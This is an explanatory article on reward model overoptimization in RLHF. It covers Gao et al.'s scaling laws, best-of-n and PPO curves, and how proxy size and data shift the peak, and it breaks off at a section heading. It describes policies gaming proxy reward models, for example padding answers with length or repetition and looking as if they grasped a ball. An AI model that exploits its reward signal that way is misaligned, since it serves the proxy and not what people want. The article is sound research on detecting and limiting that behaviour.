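# How reward model size and the amount of preference data affect reward overoptimization

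## Reward models, gold scores and the point where optimization starts to hurt

When developers optimize a language model against a learned reward model, the true quality of its answers rises to a peak and then often falls. Researchers call optimization past the peak overoptimization. With a larger reward model, or one trained on more preference comparisons, the peak is higher and the language model can drift further from its starting point before its answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure overoptimization carefully. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed a law for how the height of the peak depends on the amount of data.

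The setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of turning a raw language model into a useful assistant. People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer, so labelers compare answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the labelers, so Goodhart's law applies: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

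### From comparisons to a score

Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the preferred response. The reward model is usually built from a pretrained language model. Developers replace the final layer, which predicts the next token, with a small layer that outputs a single number (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Given a prompt and a response, the model then returns a score r.

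Labels are choices and scores are numbers, so training needs a rule that connects them. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The log odds that a labeler will prefer response A equal A's score minus the other response's score. Equal scores therefore give A a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a three-point lead gives it 95%.

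Training minimizes the logistic loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the response the labeler chose. The loss on a comparison is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. A model that scores every response the same has a loss of ln 2, about 0.693, on every comparison. Validation loss is the average loss on comparisons the model never saw in training, and a value near 0.693 means the model has learned almost nothing.

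The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five points to every score doesn't change the result. The zero point is therefore arbitrary. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

The number of comparisons can overstate the amount of preference data, because comparisons from one ranking carry less information than the same number of comparisons between unrelated responses. In OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four yields six comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36, but these overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, a single pass over it made the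 reward model overfit, so they had to process each prompt's comparisons together instead.

### Two ways to optimize against the score

The simplest method is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged but shifts the distribution of selected responses towards those the reward model scores highly. Each answer takes n times as much computation.

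Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes the response's tokens more likely if the score was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. Most of this literature uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* to prevent destructively large updates. PPO computes the ratio between the new and old probability of each action (here, each token). It clips the objective so that once the ratio has moved more than a set amount, typically 20%, in the direction that the score favors, moving it further brings no gain. On a set of simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues got an average normalized score of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

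Clipping limits how far the policy moves in one update, but not how far it moves over a whole run. To limit the total movement, many developers subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it makes the policy less likely to collapse into a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

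### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The standard measure of that departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimized policy π from the initial policy π₀, or KL distance for short:

KL = average over responses y drawn from π of log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

KL distance is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero for an unchanged policy. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* considers a policy that samples from the initial policy until a response falls in a chosen subset. Its KL distance from the initial policy is minus the logarithm of the subset's probability under that initial policy, so a subset with a probability of 1% gives a distance of about 4.6 nats.

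For best-of-n there is a formula that needs no measurement at all:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

The KL distance between the best-of-n policy and the initial policy is log n − (n−1)/n. To see why, let u be a response's percentile by reward model score, from 0 to 1. For a single sample from the initial policy, u is uniformly distributed. For the best of n samples, it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL distance is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over best-of-n samples, which equals log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u is −1/n. For n = 1,000, the formula gives 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats. Reaching 10 nats takes roughly 60,000 samples per prompt, which is why best-of-n suits only fairly light optimization.

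Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula gives an upper bound on the KL distance rather than its exact value, and that the bound can be very loose. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can do no more than always return the better one, so the true distance never exceeds ln 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The percentile argument treats u as continuous, and that assumption fails when a single response has non-negligible probability. The formula is accurate if n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below one. Long responses should usually meet this condition, but a two-word factual answer may well not.

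The formula can overstate the KL distance, but this does little harm when comparing reward models. The formula depends only on n, so two reward models at the same n have the same position on the axis. Recent work still uses it as an upper bound. For example, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) gives the KL distance as "at most" the formula's value.

PPO's KL distance has to be measured during training. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. PPO also covered far more KL distance than best-of-n for the same amount of improvement, and for the same amount of damage. A distance of 10 nats therefore represents different amounts of optimization under the two methods, so KL distance works well for comparisons within one method but shouldn't be compared directly between them. Because KL distance behaves like a squared length for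 small changes, Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of its square root, d.

### Why a gold reward model replaces people

To find where quality peaks, a researcher has to measure the true quality of the policy's answers at many points during optimization, for many reward models. This quickly gets expensive with human judges, because fitting a formula requires many points, and neighboring points differ so little in quality that each one needs many labels.

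Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human judgments by replacing people with a large, fixed reward model, the gold reward model, and treating its score as the truth. Grading another million answers then takes only computation. The gold reward model first labels pairs of responses, and those labels are used to train a second reward model, the proxy. After best-of-n or PPO has optimized the policy against the proxy, the gold reward model grades the result. The policy is never optimized against the gold score. Any gap between the proxy score and the gold score comes from the proxy's failure to learn the gold reward model's preferences.

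A gold reward model replaces human judges, but two reward models may share errors that people would catch. Researchers still use this design. Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter one in some experiments and GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, in others.

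### The 2022 experiment

All the models Gao and colleagues used came from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. The initial policy, which had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, had first been trained on human-written demonstrations, and the prompts covered a broad range of written instructions. The gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and the proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The team trained two smaller proxies but dropped them because they performed barely better than chance and did not fit the trend.

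The policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the gold reward model labeled each pair, giving 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The team held out 10% to compute validation loss, leaving 90,000 for training.

The labels contained no noise because the response with the higher gold score always won, however small the margin. The team also tried sampling labels with probabilities based on the gold reward model's confidence, but the results were noisier. Human labels are much less consistent than the noise-free ones, and the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

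Noiseless labels always mark the higher-scoring response as preferred, whether the margin is wide or narrow, so the proxy's scores come out on the wrong scale. The team corrected this afterwards by rescaling each proxy's scores to fit a set of labels that did reflect the gold reward model's confidence. They also recentred every reward model so that the initial policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of one. A gold score of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the initial policy's average. These adjustments cannot affect best-of-n, which depends only on the order of the scores, and the team thought they were unlikely to affect PPO.

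The PPO runs used no KL penalty, except for one set that varied it. In that set, the penalty made training settle at a shorter KL distance, much like stopping early, but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, so it was left out of the other runs.

For best-of-n, they sampled one large pool of N responses and reused it for every n. They sorted the pool by proxy score and calculated the probability that each response would have the highest proxy score among n picked at random. This probability is n/N for the top response, and similar counting gives the others. Averaging the gold scores, weighted by these probabilities, gives the expected gold score for each n.

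### One curve from start to finish

For a single proxy, the proxy score and the gold score, averaged over many prompts, are both zero at a KL distance of zero because of the recentring. As optimization proceeds, both scores rise, the gold score more slowly. The gold score then levels off, peaks and declines while the proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who can see only the proxy score can't tell that the gold score has started to fall.

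The peak position is the KL distance at which the gold score is highest. The peak height is the gold score at that point, measured relative to the initial policy's score. Two fitted numbers determine both.

Gold scores change much less regularly on individual prompts than on average. Gao and colleagues gave the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as an example, listing the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest among n samples. At n = 10 the top answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it was an answer about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was an answer about potholes, and the gold score had recovered to 0.55. The gold reward model therefore gave the pothole answer a higher score than the sponge, which suggests that its scores shouldn't be treated as the truth.

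Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold score to the policy moving away from the responses the proxy was trained on. The proxy learned from the initial policy's responses, and the patterns it learned stop holding as optimization changes the policy. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy will keep rewarding length well past the point where extra length helps. Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain why the gold score falls instead of leveling off. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking high proxy scores would partly pick lucky noise, but the expected gold gain would still be a fixed, positive share of the proxy gain (half, if the noise varied as much as the gold score). The gold score would therefore keep rising with the proxy score.

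## How two fitted numbers set the position and height of the peak

Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas, one for each optimization method, describe how the gold score rises and then falls. In both, R is the gold score relative to the initial policy's average, and d is the square root of the KL distance.

Best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

Each proxy reward model has its own alpha (α) and beta (β), fitted to the gold scores along its curve. Roughly, alpha determines the early gain and beta the later loss. The proxy's size and the amount of preference data used to train it affect the peak by changing these two numbers.

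### The best-of-n peak

Multiplied out, the best-of-n formula is R = αd − βd². The gain grows in proportion to d and the loss in proportion to its square, so the gain dominates at first and the loss wins in the end. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak position, and putting that position back into the formula gives the peak height:

d* = α / (2β)

R* = α² / (4β)

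In nats, the peak position is d* squared, or α²/(4β²).

In both the 2022 preprint and the version that Gao and colleagues published in 2023, the caption of a figure plotting predicted maximum scores gives the maximum as α/(2β). By their own formula, the maximum score is α²/(4β), and α/(2β) is the distance at which it occurs.

With the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.20, the peak lies at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and its height is 1.25 standard deviations of the gold score. If β falls by 25%, to 0.15, the peak's distance in nats increases by 78%, to 11.1, and its height rises by a third, to 1.67.

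The peak has moved from about n = 1,400 samples per prompt to about n = 180,000. The best-of-n formula for KL distance gives only an upper bound, but it is safe to use here to convert d back to n because the 2022 team used the same formula to compute d from n.

Few developers would sample 180,000 answers to a prompt, and they would gain little by doing so because the curve is flat near the top. With β = 0.15, sampling 1,400 answers already gives a gold score of 1.56 out of a possible 1.67. Under this formula, a quarter of the peak's KL distance always gives three quarters of its height. For best-of-n, a lower β therefore mainly gives a better score at the n a developer would use anyway (1.56 instead of 1.25 in this example).

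### The reinforcement learning peak

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β·log d − β. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1. At that point the bracket in the original formula, α − β·log d, is equal to β, which makes the height easy to write down:

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

R* = β·d*

Beta is now inside an exponential, so the peak position is far more sensitive to it. The table below keeps α = 1 and cuts beta by a quarter at each step. The coefficients are illustrative, and the two methods' betas aren't comparable because they multiply different quantities.

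| Method | Beta | Peak position (nats) | Peak height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.20 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-n | 0.15 | 11.1 | 1.67 |
| Best-of-n | 0.1125 | 19.8 | 2.22 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.375 | 28 | 1.99 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.281 | 166 | 3.62 |

Each cut multiplies the distance to the best-of-n peak by 1.78. Under reinforcement learning, the first cut multiplies the distance to the peak by 3.8 and the second by 5.9.

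OpenAI reported in 2022 that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to drop. Under the formula, a peak at 10 nats means alpha is about 2.15 times beta. Cutting beta by a quarter while keeping alpha fixed would move the peak to about 42 nats.

The same sensitivity magnifies errors in the fitted numbers. If the fitted beta is 5% too low, a peak actually at 10 nats will appear to be at 12.5 nats. In the last row of the table, the same error would put the peak about 45% too far out. Predictions of the peak position under reinforcement learning are therefore less reliable than predictions of the gold score at a distance where it has been measured.

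The reinforcement learning curve also climbs faster to its peak and falls more slowly after it. At a quarter of the peak's KL distance, it reaches 85% of its peak height. It has lost the whole gain by about 7.4 times the peak's KL distance, compared with four times for best-of-n.

### How well the formulas hold up

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. They could not have tailored it to those scores, since they chose it before collecting them. The extrapolation is still fairly short, because going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2. A peak at 11.1 nats, like the one in the example above, would lie beyond the last point.

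The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. The team fitted alpha and beta to the early part of each curve and checked the prediction against the rest, but the published version notes that they had already seen all the data when they chose the formula.

It also can't be right near the starting point. As d approaches zero, −log d grows without limit, so the curve has infinite slope at the origin. Taken literally, the first tiny change to the policy would bring an unlimited rate of improvement. The team knew this and tried two alternatives with a finite slope:

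- Replacing log d with log(1 + d) gave much worse extrapolation.
- A power law, R = d(α − β·d^γ), needed a third fitted number, and the best fits had a small γ. For small γ, d^γ is close to 1 + γ·log d, which leads back to the logarithmic formula.

With γ = 1 the power law is exactly the best-of-n formula, so the two formulas belong to one family.

A proof by Aouad and colleagues gives an idea of how far the trouble at the origin extends. They assume that gold scores under the initial policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality from information theory then limits the average gain of any policy at KL distance K to K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive number t. The value of t that makes this limit tightest is √(2K)/σ, which gives

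gain ≤ σ·√(2K) = √2·σ·d

No policy can gain more than about 1.41 standard deviations per unit of d, however good its reward model. The reinforcement learning formula with α = 1 and β = 0.5 gives gains above this limit when the KL divergence is below about 0.19 nats. Its peak is at 7.4 nats, so this error has little effect on the peak's position or height.

The limit also helps explain why the best-of-n formula starts out as a straight line in d. With a perfect reward model and normally distributed gold scores, the best of 1,000 answers would on average be 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, at d = 2.43. That is 1.33 per unit of d, close to the limit of 1.41. Alpha is the formula's slope at the origin, so it can't exceed 1.41 either if the normal assumption holds. The disputed caption would give the right height only if alpha were 2, which is above that limit.

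In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) independently tested the formulas on direct preference optimization and two related methods, which train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven strengths of KL constraint. In place of a gold score, they used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. But a quadratic in d, the same kind of curve as the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning formula.

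The two curves can look alike over the measured range even though their peaks respond very differently to beta. Rafailov and colleagues' data are not enough to distinguish them. A lower beta brings a later and higher peak under either formula (as long as alpha exceeds beta, in the reinforcement learning case), but the exponential response holds only if the logarithmic formula is correct.

### What alpha and beta may stand for

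Alpha and beta describe a measured curve, but Gao and colleagues also suggested a cause for each. They think alpha reflects how much of the optimization goes into selecting for random error in the proxy, and beta reflects the proxy's failure on responses unlike its training data. They call these effects regressional and extremal Goodhart, terms from a 2018 taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

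The argument for α builds on the case of independent, normally distributed noise, where a fixed share of every gain in proxy score is also a gain in gold score. That share is the gold score's variance divided by the sum of the gold score's variance and the noise's variance. Suppose the proxy score rises by 1.25 per unit of d and the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance. Then the share is 80%, so the gold score rises by 1 per unit of d and α = 1. The difference between the two slopes, 0.25, is the part of the proxy's rise that comes from selecting for errors that happen to raise the proxy score.

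This interpretation has two weak points. First, it assumes that the proxy score is linear in d, but a straight line fitted the proxy scores poorly, even though the curves looked nearly straight, and the team never found a satisfactory formula for them. Second, misleading correlations, such as one between length and quality, can also lower alpha in the same way as noise.

Another reason alpha can't be a clean measure of noise in reinforcement learning is that its value depends on the unit of distance. Alpha is the gold score at d = 1, not the slope at the origin, so measuring KL distance in bits instead of nats would mix some of beta into it.

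The interpretation of beta has less support than that of alpha. In the preprint, Gao and colleagues linked beta to failures on unfamiliar responses and interpreted its smooth decrease with reward model size as a sign of growing robustness. In the version published the next year, they kept the interpretation of alpha but dropped this passage, stating only that the decline after the peak must come from either noise that breaks the assumptions or another form of Goodhart's law.

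Some kinds of noise can make the gold score decline. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies proxies equal to the true value plus independent error, and considers a policy that keeps only responses above some proxy score. If the error is light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are very rare, raising the threshold makes the average true value grow without limit, provided that the true value has no upper bound. If the error is heavy-tailed enough, the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from huge errors, and the average true value falls back to that of the initial policy. In that case, the gold score would rise and then fall with no change in how well the proxy works on unfamiliar responses.

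However, heavy tails don't seem to be the explanation for ordinary reward models. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter chat model with Starling, an open reward model, and the scores were close to normally distributed. They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme rewards. If the chat model used the best of these sequences 1% of the time, the KL divergence would be about 13 nats and the average reward would rise by less than 0.03. These results are only indirect evidence about the errors, because they measure the rewards, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors are probably not independent of quality.

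One way to test for that is to check whether the average gold score falls below its starting value. Independent error of any shape, heavy-tailed or not, cannot push it that low, because a better response always has at least as good a chance of selection as a worse one with the same error. Both fitted formulas do go below zero if optimization continues far enough. An actual drop below the starting value must come from a proxy that rewards something harmful to quality, which is much closer to the preprint's interpretation of beta.

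The two causes probably don't separate as neatly as the two coefficients do. When the first author posted a summary of the work online under the username leogao, one reader objected that there was no reason for them to separate that way. The reply defended the separation for the simple noise case but conceded that "the rest is a bit blurry".

The interpretation does lead to a prediction about retraining. Suppose developers split a run into k rounds, training a new reward model on fresh comparisons at the start of each, so that each round covers a distance of d/k. If alpha and beta stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold score is

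R = d(α − β·log d + β·log k)

Retraining over k rounds gains β·d·log k more than a single run over the same distance. It offsets the loss from β but leaves α's contribution unchanged, as one would expect if fresh data fixes failures on unfamiliar responses but not random error. Taken literally, the formula also implies that k rounds would put the peak k times as far out in d and make it k times as high, with no diminishing returns.

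Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, small proxies and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, as predicted. But for most variants the gains faded after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth, so the assumption of constant coefficients seems too optimistic. The experiment also can't isolate beta, because the best results came from pooling the comparisons from all rounds, which gave each new reward model both more and fresher data.

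## What a larger reward model does to the peak

To isolate the effect of reward model size, Gao and colleagues trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the same 90,000 comparisons and optimized the same 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each. The peak came later and was higher with larger proxies.

In *Lecture 9* of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert reads the resulting curves as showing that those for larger proxies peak later and then fall more gently, and that those for small proxies fall much more sharply under reinforcement learning.

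### How alpha and beta change with size

For best-of-n, both coefficients change smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. Doubling the parameter count therefore changes them by about the same amount whether the reward model starts with 3 million parameters or 1.5 billion.

As the proxy grows, beta falls and alpha should rise. A proxy that barely beats chance picks answers almost at random, so its alpha is close to zero. The alpha of a perfect proxy would be near 1.41, the ceiling for normally distributed gold scores.

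The best-of-n peak lies at d = α/(2β), so a lower β or a higher α moves the peak to a larger d. Its height, α²/(4β), is α/2 times that position, so any change that moves the peak out without lowering α also raises it. A lower β also makes the turn gentler, because the slope of the best-of-n curve falls at a constant rate of 2β.

Which coefficient matters more depends on how many answers (n) the developer samples. Raising alpha by 0.05 adds 0.05·d to the gold score, and lowering beta by 0.05 adds 0.05·d². At n = 4, where d is about 0.8, the change in alpha adds 0.040 and the change in beta adds 0.032. At n = 1,000, the change in alpha adds 0.12 and the change in beta adds 0.30.

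For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that they could use the same alpha for every proxy and vary only beta. The fitted betas fell along a smooth curve as the proxies grew. The table below shows how this changes the peak, using invented coefficients. Alpha is always 1, and beta falls by 0.05 with each tenfold increase in proxy size.

| Proxy parameters | Beta | Peak position (nats) | Peak height | Gold score at 20 nats |
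|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 0.50 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 1.12 |
| 30 million | 0.45 | 11.5 | 1.53 | 1.46 |
| 300 million | 0.40 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 3 billion | 0.35 | 41.0 | 2.24 | 2.13 |

At a fixed KL distance of 20 nats, each tenfold increase in reward model size adds about a third of a standard deviation. At the peak, the gain grows from 0.17 for the first tenfold increase to 0.45 for the last. A developer gets the growing gains only by optimizing to a greater KL distance with each larger proxy, and the estimates of these gains depend on the logarithmic formula, which is less well tested.

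The fitted curves suggest that reward model size matters little for a lightly optimized policy and a great deal for a heavily optimized one. Because all sizes share the same alpha, and the gold score equals alpha at d = 1, the curves meet at a distance of one nat. The formula therefore predicts the same gold score there for a 3-million-parameter proxy as for one with 3 billion parameters, and a higher score for the smaller proxy at shorter distances. That prediction is hard to believe, and the formula is known to fail near the origin.

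Alpha changes with reward model size under best-of-n but stays almost constant under reinforcement learning. This also counts against interpreting alpha as a measure of the proxy's random error, because that error doesn't depend on which method later optimizes against the proxy. If alpha measured it, alpha should change with size under both methods or under neither.

The team fitted the proxy scores with the same formulas. For best-of-n, the betas were much lower than for the gold scores, so the proxy score climbs in nearly a straight line while the gold score curves downward. The gap between them is the difference in alpha times d, plus the difference in beta times d². A larger proxy lowers the gold beta, which shrinks the d² term, the part of the gap that grows fastest. The proxy fits predicted scores that were too low when extrapolated to larger distances.

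### Which peaks the experiment reached

The best-of-n runs stopped at n = 60,000, or d = 3.16. By the formula, the gold score peaks within that range only if beta is at least 16% of alpha. Otherwise it is still rising at the last measurement, and the peak is inferred from the fit. Beta shrinks relative to alpha as proxies grow, so the peaks for larger proxies move beyond the measured range.

The paper's plot of maximum best-of-n scores against proxy size shows values calculated from the fitted coefficients, not measured maxima. Its caption gives the maximum as α/(2β). If the plotted values come from that formula, they are peak positions, and the true heights are α/2 times as large. Since α changes with proxy size, the mistake would distort the trend as well as the scale. Recalculating the heights from α and β avoids this problem.

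The height of the peak can be inferred much more reliably than its position. Suppose a fit puts the peak at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt to reach. At n = 60,000 samples, the gold score would already be 96% of its maximum, so estimating the height takes little extrapolation. But it is hard to tell from the data whether the curve peaks at 16 nats or at 25.

By Lambert's reading, reinforcement learning covers about ten times as much KL distance as best-of-n, so its curves show the peak more directly. For the same rise in proxy score, PPO at first gained less gold score than best-of-n, but it later peaked at a higher gold score.

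Comparing proxies after the same number of PPO steps can be misleading. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that PPO improved the policy more slowly against their largest proxy (1.3 billion parameters), and extended that run from 3,000 to 6,000 steps. After 3,000 steps, a large proxy may look robust only because the policy has not yet moved far enough to exploit it. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing gold scores at equal KL distance.

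Enlarging the policy does not move the peak in this way. With a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model, a 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance.

### Why size might help

One possible explanation is that a larger proxy inherits better features from pretraining, which uses far more text than 90,000 comparisons contain. If the pretrained model already represents whether an answer is relevant or correct, the reward model only has to learn from the comparisons how much weight to give each.

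There is good evidence that pretraining shapes a reward model's judgments. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared reward models that differed in their pretraining seed, the random number that fixes details such as the initial weights. Pairs that shared a pretraining seed ranked responses much more similarly than pairs that didn't. But this doesn't show that larger models learn better features from pretraining. The size sweep doesn't show it either, because parameter count and the quality of pretraining rose together. Separating their effects would require comparing proxy reward models of the same size with different amounts of pretraining.

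Small proxies may also rely more than larger ones on surface cues, such as length. Proxies do reward length. In other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, Gao and colleagues saw optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. When Coste and colleagues asked a policy trained against a single 44-million-parameter proxy for the closest airport to Seattle, it named the right one and then repeated, with small variations, that the airport was a major hub and a popular destination. It is plausible that larger proxies reward length less, but neither group compared proxies of different sizes on this.

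Results from open reward models give some reason to doubt that size protects against exploitation. *HARVE* (2026) reports tests of eight models, with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters, on pairs containing a good response and one altered to exploit reward models. On average, the models scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. One attack, hedge stripping, was far more effective: a 3-billion-parameter model scored the good response higher in only 21% of pairs, and an 8-billion-parameter model in 40%. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse in most categories than two models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters from another developer. These models also differ in training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size alone, but it does show that a large reward model can still be exploited with simple changes to a response.

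The remaining explanation is that larger proxies make smaller errors on responses unlike their training data. Such errors would do little harm at first and more as the policy drifts. This matches the results under reinforcement learning, where alpha stays constant and beta falls as the proxy gets larger.

Overoptimization dropped when Wolf and colleagues retrained the proxy on the policy's newer responses, which supports the underlying mechanism. A result from Coste and colleagues also supports it. They trained five proxies on identical data, varying only the random seed for the final layer and the order of the examples. When PPO optimized the average of the five scores, the variance between them nearly tripled over the run. The proxies scored familiar responses similarly, but their scores differed more as the policy moved away from those responses.

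But all five proxies had 44 million parameters, so this result can't show that the disagreement shrinks with size. Eisenstein and colleagues tested several sizes. They used one reward model to pick the best of n responses, then scored that response with other reward models. Those with the same pretraining seed as the model that picked it gave it higher scores than those with a different seed, and this gap did not disappear at larger sizes. Larger reward models evidently still have some errors, at least those that come from a particular pretraining run.

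These explanations overlap. Better features could be why a proxy makes smaller errors on unfamiliar responses, and a bias toward length becomes such an error once answers grow longer than any in the training data. The last explanation has the best support, mainly because it fits how the coefficients change, but none of these studies measured errors on unfamiliar responses across the range of reward model sizes.

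### Is the larger proxy better, or just more like its judge?

The most serious objection to the size sweep is that some of the improvement may come from larger proxies being more similar to the gold reward model, and that part would not appear with human judges. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from the same GPT-3 series as the proxies, which ranged from 3 million parameters, 2,000 times smaller than the gold model, to 3 billion, half its size.

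A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose the gold score is the sum of true quality, with a variance of 1, and a quirk, such as extra points for bulleted lists, with a variance of 0.25. The two are independent and normally distributed. One proxy learns only quality, and another learns both. At any n, best-of-n with the second proxy raises the gold score 12% more than with the first, but raises true quality 11% less. Ranking the proxies by gold score would therefore put the worse one first.

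This is fine within the experiment, because the gold score is the truth by definition and the proxy is supposed to learn it, quirks included. It becomes a problem when the sweep is used to predict what a larger reward model would do with human labels. Coste and colleagues explain that the gold reward model is usually much larger than the proxies in order to imitate human preferences, which are too complex for a finite network to capture. A gold model only twice the size of the proxy imitates them poorly.

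A reader of leogao's summary pointed out that a very large proxy reward model with plenty of data should closely approximate the gold reward model. Optimizing against the proxy would then be almost the same as optimizing the gold score directly, so overoptimization would no longer be visible.

Gao and colleagues warn in their preprint that the results may not carry over to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. In the version published in 2023, they add that the method can give only "a lower bound on overoptimization", and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold reward model in scale. If so, the sweep overrates the largest proxies the most, and therefore overstates how much each increase in size helps.

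They also noted that the setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A larger proxy would learn to reward the appearance of grasping more accurately.

The most direct evidence on how much error similar models share comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who studied reward models and the responses they select. They found that a judge overrates the responses a proxy selects when the two share pretraining. But the effect was strongest when the two models came from the same pretraining run. The proxies and the gold reward model in the size sweep were GPT-3 models of different sizes, so they shared a model family but not a pretraining run, and the bias there may well be smaller.

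Studies of general language models suggest that a shared family still matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, so a good proxy may share errors even with a judge from another family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. Neither study tested reward models under optimization, so they make the objection credible but don't measure the size of the effect.

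Some of the size trend is hard to explain by the proxies' resemblance to the gold reward model. Beta falls smoothly over the whole range, including among proxies hundreds of times smaller than the gold model. If similarity in size were the main cause, the improvement would probably be concentrated among the largest proxies. A shared model family can't explain the trend alone either, since every proxy belonged to it, though larger proxies might be better at reproducing the family's tendencies.

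The benefit of a larger proxy doesn't depend on the proxy and the gold reward model coming from the same family. Coste and colleagues found a similar size trend for best-of-n with Pythia proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model from another family. Aouad and colleagues made the two more different, with Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters and a Llama-based gold reward model of 70 billion, although they mainly studied the amount of data. These experiments don't show how much of the benefit measured in 2022 came from a shared family.

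To test whether this resemblance matters, researchers would have to repeat the sweep over the same proxy sizes with several gold reward models of various sizes, some from the same family and some from others. Each gold model would need to label its own training data, so that every proxy was trained on the preferences later used to grade it. If beta fell less steeply with proxy size under larger or unrelated gold models, the difference would be an estimate of how much the resemblance between proxy and gold model had contributed. Neither Coste and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues varied the gold reward model in this way.

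## What more preference comparisons do to the peak

Like enlarging the reward model, training it on more comparisons raises the peak, but the returns diminish quickly. The best current estimate is that the peak height grows with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues proposed this law in September 2026. Four years earlier, Gao and colleagues had varied the amount of data and found no clean pattern in the coefficients.

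### The 2022 data sweep

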